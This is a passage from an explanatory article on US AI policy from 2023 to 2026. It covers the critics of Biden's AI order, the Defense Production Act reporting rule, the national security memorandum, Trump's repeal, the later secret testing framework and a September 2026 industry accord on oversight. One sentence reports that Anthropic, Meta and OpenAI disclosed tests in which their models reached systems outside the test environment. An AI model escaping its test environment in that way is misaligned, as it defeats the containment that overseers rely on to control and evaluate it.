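Cruz wrote that the order would "protect powerful and established AI companies". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University and a former White House adviser, had made a similar argument to POLITICO about licensing, saying that any limit on who may work on risky AI would give today's leading companies the advantage. Open Philanthropy argued instead that rules aimed at the most powerful models put costs on companies that already have vast resources, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, while sparing startups and independent researchers, whose systems are less dangerous.

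The two sides were partly talking about different rules. A license can keep a newcomer out of the market while it waits for approval, and an established company can wait longer. Section 4.2 required reports rather than licenses, and only from developers and cluster owners operating at a scale that few could afford, so Open Philanthropy had the better argument about the order Biden signed. Venkatasubramanian's objection applies more strongly to Alstott's third recommendation, which could have delayed the release of an unsafe model.

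Open Philanthropy's argument would have weakened over time if the Commerce Department had never raised the threshold, because smaller companies would also have crossed it, and a lawyer's time takes up a larger share of their budgets.

Critics also suspected that attention to future catastrophes might benefit industry less directly, by crowding out rules on harms that AI was already causing. The order partly supports this suspicion. It covered discrimination and workers at length, but it did not require companies to report what they found about bias.

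The argument has since moved to open models, which anyone can download and modify. Hallas (2026) reported in *Big Tech is leading AI safety guardrail calls* that critics see the safety campaign as a way to sideline American companies that favor open models.

### Congress and the later reports

The first congressional letter on a related subject was bipartisan. On December 14, 2023, House Science Committee leaders Frank Lucas and Zoe Lofgren and four colleagues wrote to the director of NIST with concerns about research grants from its new AI Safety Institute. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* quotes their complaint that findings in the field are "often self-referential" and lack the quality that comes from outside criticism. They asked for a staff briefing on how NIST would choose recipients.

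POLITICO covered the letter on December 26 as a warning about a grant to a think tank with ties to tech. Nextgov described a dispute about scientific quality and did not name an intended recipient or mention effective altruism. The RAND story could not have prompted the letter, which came first, and Nextgov's report does not link the letter to the October story.

Cruz's letter nine months later was more hostile. He relied on sources other than Bordelon's series for his central charge, that the order was a plan to control speech and that RAND had earlier helped the administration censor social media. He cited RAND's separate work on misinformation, including two Homeland Security contracts from 2021 and 2022. He also cited a RAND paper that discussed requirements for content moderation, but RAND published it in April 2024, almost six months after the order. Section 4.2 of the order does not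 tell companies what their models may say. Cruz asked RAND to explain its part in the order in detail, and to name everyone who had worked on it, by September 27, 2024.

He also wrote to federal agencies that year about staff who had come in under the 1970 personnel law. In April 2026, the Washington Examiner reported on documents from a Freedom of Information Act request. They show that Matheny, while at the White House, used the law to bring in Ben Buchanan to help the administration with AI policy. Buchanan came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank that Matheny had founded. Open Philanthropy gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of the center's funding.

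Unlike the Horizon fellows, Buchanan was paid with taxpayers' money. Georgetown kept paying his salary and benefits, but the federal government reimbursed it every month. The Examiner also connected him to Anthropic through export controls on advanced chips. He helped design the controls, and Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep them in a 2025 letter. The first of those controls dates from October 2022, more than two years before the letter, so the letter shows that Anthropic liked the policy but is little evidence of where the policy came from.

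Buchanan told the Examiner that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and had answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He added that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The Examiner cautioned that ties to CSET do not mean the think tank or its donors dictated anyone's opinions.

By then the Trump administration had taken up the broader charge. In November 2025 David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said that Open Philanthropy's "propaganda money" had turned Americans against the technology. Fortune (2025) reported that he cited a poll in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in so many other ways that the gap can't be attributed to one funder. The same story included the reply that the money supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on AI's risks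 and benefits. Forlini (2026) reported in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that critics of the administration call its attacks a distraction from growing public concern about AI.

### Was the coverage fair?

Effective altruists disagreed about whether the coverage was fair. Those who thought it unfair said that POLITICO held criticism of the movement to a lower standard than defenses of it. For example, the October story reported Open Philanthropy's argument about large companies and said that many experts disputed it, but in these readers' view never explained why it was wrong. They also objected to a quotation in which Venkatasubramanian reduced concern about long-term risk to a "Terminator" plot. He had gone on to ask how likely such outcomes were and how anyone could know. Effective altruists had written about those questions at length, and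 these readers said a reporter could have found that work with a quick search.

Others thought the stories raised legitimate questions. One commenter disliked the mocking tone but still considered it reasonable to ask about Open Philanthropy's investments, board seats and family ties to AI companies. Another argued that the funder's influence in Congress was a fact, and that the movement had written mostly for people who already accepted its premises. A third, who had followed Bordelon's work, saw no special hostility in the stories because Bordelon wrote about other tech lobbies in the same way. The December 3 story on staffers funded by Google and Microsoft supports that reading.

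The most useful suggestion came from a commenter who proposed comparing Horizon with other industries' foundations and fellowships, and guessed with 70% confidence that Horizon would not look unusually risky. Lazzaro reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. That was about 24 times Open Philanthropy's grant for that year's fellows. Spending is a crude measure, though, because fellows work on the same Senate staffs that lobbyists have to ask for meetings.

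## Objections, the national security memorandum, and repeal

Some critics asked who had influenced Executive Order 14110, and others objected to its requirements. Trade groups complained that the order was too broad and moved too quickly, start-ups complained about the paperwork, and conservatives objected to its legal basis.

### Objections from industry

FedScoop's *Tech groups push back on Biden AI executive order* reported complaints from three associations. Carl Szabo of NetChoice, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, called the order a "red tape wishlist" that would keep new companies out of the market and said it put any AI investment "at risk of being shut down at the whims of government bureaucrats". The order gave officials no such power. Szabo's objection to the order's breadth was stronger, although most of its instructions were to federal agencies rather than companies.

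It is also unclear how many of NetChoice's members agreed with him. Axios noted that Meta, Google and Amazon also belonged to industry groups that had welcomed the order. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, said he was confident that the company's existing practices would "align with its principles". A company can praise a policy itself while an association it belongs to attacks it, but associations also take positions that some members don't share.

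The US Chamber of Commerce was more concerned about speed. Tom Quaadman, who ran its technology center, said the short, overlapping deadlines would leave too little time for outside input and lead to "ill-informed rulemaking". The White House later reported that agencies had met every deadline, but that doesn't refute his objection, because they could have done so by rushing. The reporting requirement gives his complaint some support, because the Commerce Department surveyed companies more than seven months before it published a proposed rule for comment.

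The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), whose members include Adobe, Apple and Google, offered "top-level support" for the order. Its policy chief, Paul Lekas, liked the focus on high-risk uses of foundation models but said the requirements on companies were not "well calibrated" to those risks. That criticism is hard to reconcile with how light the requirements were, since companies mainly had to file reports about models larger than any then in existence. Lekas also objected to the order directing the Federal Trade Commission to focus on competition in AI, which he thought would weaken the country's technological lead.

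Start-ups worried about the cost of compliance. The Washington Times (2024) quoted Esube Bekele, who oversaw AI investments at In-Q-Tel, the intelligence agencies' taxpayer-funded investment group, as describing "a fear from the smaller startups" about the reporting requirement. Few of them had reason to fear it then, because even GPT-4 was below the main threshold, but the threshold for biology models was much lower.

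Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made a less direct argument in the same story. He expected officials to regulate AI through private pressure and threats, which he compared to the sword of Damocles, which "need only hang in the room" to do damage. Such pressure leaves little public evidence, so his prediction is hard to test. If officials did pressure companies to keep their voluntary pledges, the effect on what the companies published was modest. The researchers who scored the 16 signatories at the end of 2024 found public evidence for only about half of what the companies had promised.

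Jake Denton of the Heritage Foundation had called the July pledges toothless. In *Biden's push to regulate new tech is 'misguided,' expert warns*, he told Lee (2024) that the order wrongly focused on model size and computing power instead of how people use a model. He also predicted inconsistent enforcement, because the reporting requirements were loose and companies know far more about their models than regulators do. Ben Buchanan, Biden's AI adviser, defended the reporting requirements by saying that the government needed to know whether systems were safe before release, and that companies "need to meet that bar". His first point is a fair answer to Denton, since a rule based on use would often apply only after release. His second point overstates the order, which did not set a safety standard for companies to meet.

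### The Defense Production Act

Conservatives also argued that the administration had used the wrong law. Robusto reports in *Trump’s Week One Actions on AI, What’s Affected, and What Comes Next?* that some Republicans in Congress called the reporting duty a flawed application of the Defense Production Act. One form of the argument is that Congress passed the act during the Korean War so that presidents could secure military supplies, that presidents should save it for emergencies, and that AI was not an emergency.

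The Commerce Department responded in its 2024 Federal Register proposal. The act defines national defense to include homeland security and "any directly related activity", and none of the passages the department cited requires an emergency for the government to collect information.

It is harder to say whether all the information Commerce wanted had enough to do with defense production. The link is clear for reliability and cybersecurity, because the military needs to know whether it can trust a model inside a weapon or a surveillance system. It is weaker for tests of whether a model could help terrorists make biological weapons. Commerce argued that it had to prepare the defense industry for such misuse, but this is mainly a public safety problem. A law written for AI would have avoided this difficulty, but Congress had not passed one.

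### The proposed reporting rule

The proposal of September 11, 2024, would have required quarterly reports from developers and cluster owners, at nearly the same thresholds as the order. After a company gave notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security would have sent it questions. According to Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes Reporting Requirements*, the company would have had 30 days to answer. Companies that had completed the January survey would have needed to report only changes. A company that no longer met the criteria would have had to keep filing until it had sent seven quarterly reports with nothing new.

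The bureau promised to treat the answers as confidential. Confidentiality protected trade secrets and details of companies' defenses, but it also meant the public would have had to trust officials to notice a problem and act on it.

Comments on the proposal closed on October 11, less than four weeks before the presidential election. The Biden administration never published a final rule. On his first day back in office, President Trump froze pending regulations, which stopped this proposal and another that would have required cloud companies to report foreign customers who were training large models.

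### The national security memorandum

Biden signed the national security memorandum on October 24, 2024. Executive Order 14110 had called for it because much of the order did not apply to military and intelligence systems. AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* classifies it as applying mainly to the government rather than to private companies.

The memorandum divided the testing of advanced models among several agencies. It made NIST's AI Safety Institute the government's main contact with private developers for voluntary tests before and after release. Within 180 days, the institute was to seek early access to at least two frontier models to test whether they could aid cyberattacks, speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons, or carry out malicious actions on their own. The National Security Agency (NSA) was to develop the ability to run classified cyber tests. The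 Energy Department was to do the same for nuclear and radiological risks, because testing for them requires knowledge that a civilian institute can't hold.

Companies could refuse to take part. The institute already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. These agreements did not provide for publishing the results, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

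A companion framework restricted what national security agencies could do with AI. Among other things, it prohibited them from using AI to:

- track people solely because they exercise constitutional rights such as free speech
- infer someone's religion, ethnicity or political identity from biometric data alone
- make the final decision on a person's immigration status
- remove human control from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons

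These limits were firmer than anything the administration had asked of AI companies, but they were still executive policy, which a later president could change without Congress.

It is unclear whether the memorandum remains in force. In late January 2025, Robusto wrote that it was still "in play", although much of it depended on the AI Safety Institute. On June 5, 2026, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum-11 on the same subject. It directs agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to national security staff and to ensure the systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The Congressional Research Service's account of the new memorandum does not mention Biden's or address whether its prohibitions on certain uses still apply. AGORA lists Biden's memorandum as enacted, but that shows only that a president issued it.

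### What the revocation ended

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, through an order that rescinded many of Biden's actions. Three days later, he told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's AI order and to suspend or revise whatever conflicted with "America's global AI dominance".

Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* later said the second order had "effectively ended safety testing requirements". This overstates Biden's order, which had required reports on tests rather than the tests themselves.

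Robusto thought the immediate effect was limited. Completed work, such as NIST's guidance on the risks of generative AI, remained after the repeal. A pilot program that gave researchers access to computing power had funding planned until January 2026, and he expected its existing projects to continue. The budget office's rules on agencies' own use of AI were in more danger, because Trump gave the office 60 days to revise them.

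The AI Safety Institute also survived, because the Commerce Department had created it under older powers. Robusto had hoped it would continue and predicted that it would be renamed. His employer, Americans for Responsible Innovation, had campaigned for the institute. In June 2025 the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

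The July 2023 pledges did not need to be revoked because they were never government rules. Companies have continued to cite them. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*, published in June 2026, lists developers' adoption of "White House voluntary commitments" among the existing building blocks of a national safety framework.

### The return of government review

By May 2026 the administration was considering government reviews of new models. Platformer attributed the change to Anthropic's Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that officials considered it a national security risk.

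On June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directs agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to select. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, a rejected draft from May had allowed 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14.

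The order states that nothing in its section on model releases authorizes mandatory licensing. This assurance soon looked weak. On June 12 the White House imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Later that month it pressed OpenAI to limit its new model, Sol, to about 20 approved partners.

POLITICO reported on June 26 that executives at leading AI companies considered this ad hoc approach more damaging than anything the Biden administration had proposed. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026) relayed the story. One unnamed executive called the result "a de facto European-style licensing regime". Lekas, who had found Biden's order poorly calibrated, now saw "a real need for a formal process". Companies were reportedly afraid to press the White House for clarity in case it retaliated with more controls.

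Saif Khan, a Commerce Department adviser under Biden, told POLITICO that officials had dismissed AI's risks and so had not prepared or hired experts. He called the resulting policy "opaque, almost vibes-based". Dean Ball, a former Trump official about to join OpenAI, thought the administration's concerns were entirely legitimate but that it was probably overreacting. The White House replied that Trump aimed to keep America dominant in AI, and pointed to faster permits for AI infrastructure and his efforts to stop state regulation.

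Most of these sources had a stake in the argument. The executives wanted fewer obstacles to their products, and Khan was defending an administration he had worked for. But their comparison is right on the main point, that Biden's order let officials ask questions about a model, while the Trump administration restricted who could use one.

### A framework that the public cannot read

The White House said on August 3 that it had finished the voluntary testing framework the June order required, but it did not disclose the document or its testing metrics (Wang 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It discussed the framework with major AI companies the next day.

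Outsiders know about the framework only from people familiar with the discussions. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk. One of her sources said that it does not clearly define either "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". During the review, companies would keep the model in a high-security environment and limit their own employees' access. If that is accurate, the framework addresses the risk that a company might use a dangerous model internally before releasing it. Biden's order addressed that risk only through reports.

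Open models appear to fall outside the framework. This spares their developers a review, but some worry that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. The framework also leaves out the Chinese open models that most concern U.S. officials.

Keeping the cyber test secret makes sense because publishing it could show adversaries which attacks the government can detect, as Hickok (2026) acknowledged in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*. But she pointed out that the June order doesn't require even an unclassified summary for Congress, and that the administration had asked CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. Protecting test questions doesn't explain withholding the framework's definitions and procedures from the public.

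People who usually disagree about regulation objected to the secrecy. Thierer, who had warned about private pressure under Biden, said the "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" looked set to be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's approach. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-sponsored a bill on frontier AI, wanted oversight in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that a coalition of groups from the left and right was asking the White House to publish the document. The White House had not done so by September 10, according to CBS News.

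### The accord of September 2026

On September 29, Trump signed an order that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The same day, he and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. All of these companies except xAI had signed the Biden-era pledges.

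*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described the accord's four layers of oversight. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep them from hacking other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, an outside auditor should check them independently, and a board committee should make sure the company fixes any problems. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed tests in which their models reached systems outside the test environment.

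Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". Like the 2023 pledges, the accord left open the possibility of later legislation.

| Measure | Who reports or submits models | Legal force | What is public |
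|---|---|---|---|
| Pledges of July 2023 | Seven companies at first, later 16 | None | The pledges and whatever companies publish |
| Executive Order 14110 | Developers and cluster owners above the thresholds | Mandatory reports, no approval needed | The rules, but not companies' reports |
| Order 14409 and the August framework | Developers who volunteer a model | None | The order, but not the test or the framework |
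| Accord of September 2026 | Six companies, to auditors and their own boards | None | The accord |

The accord improves on the 2023 pledges by calling for an outside auditor and making a board committee responsible for fixing what the auditor finds. But the 2023 pledges included public reports on significant new models, and neither Mascellino nor Basu mentions a similar promise in the accord. Without one, an auditor could find serious failures without anyone else outside the company learning about them.

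The August framework goes further than Biden's order in one respect, because government testers can examine a model themselves instead of relying on its developer's account. But its scope is narrower, since the June order's test covers only cyber abilities, while Biden's reporting rules also covered biological weapons and self-replication. A developer could also formally decline the review, though after the export controls of June 2026 it might reasonably doubt that refusing was safe.
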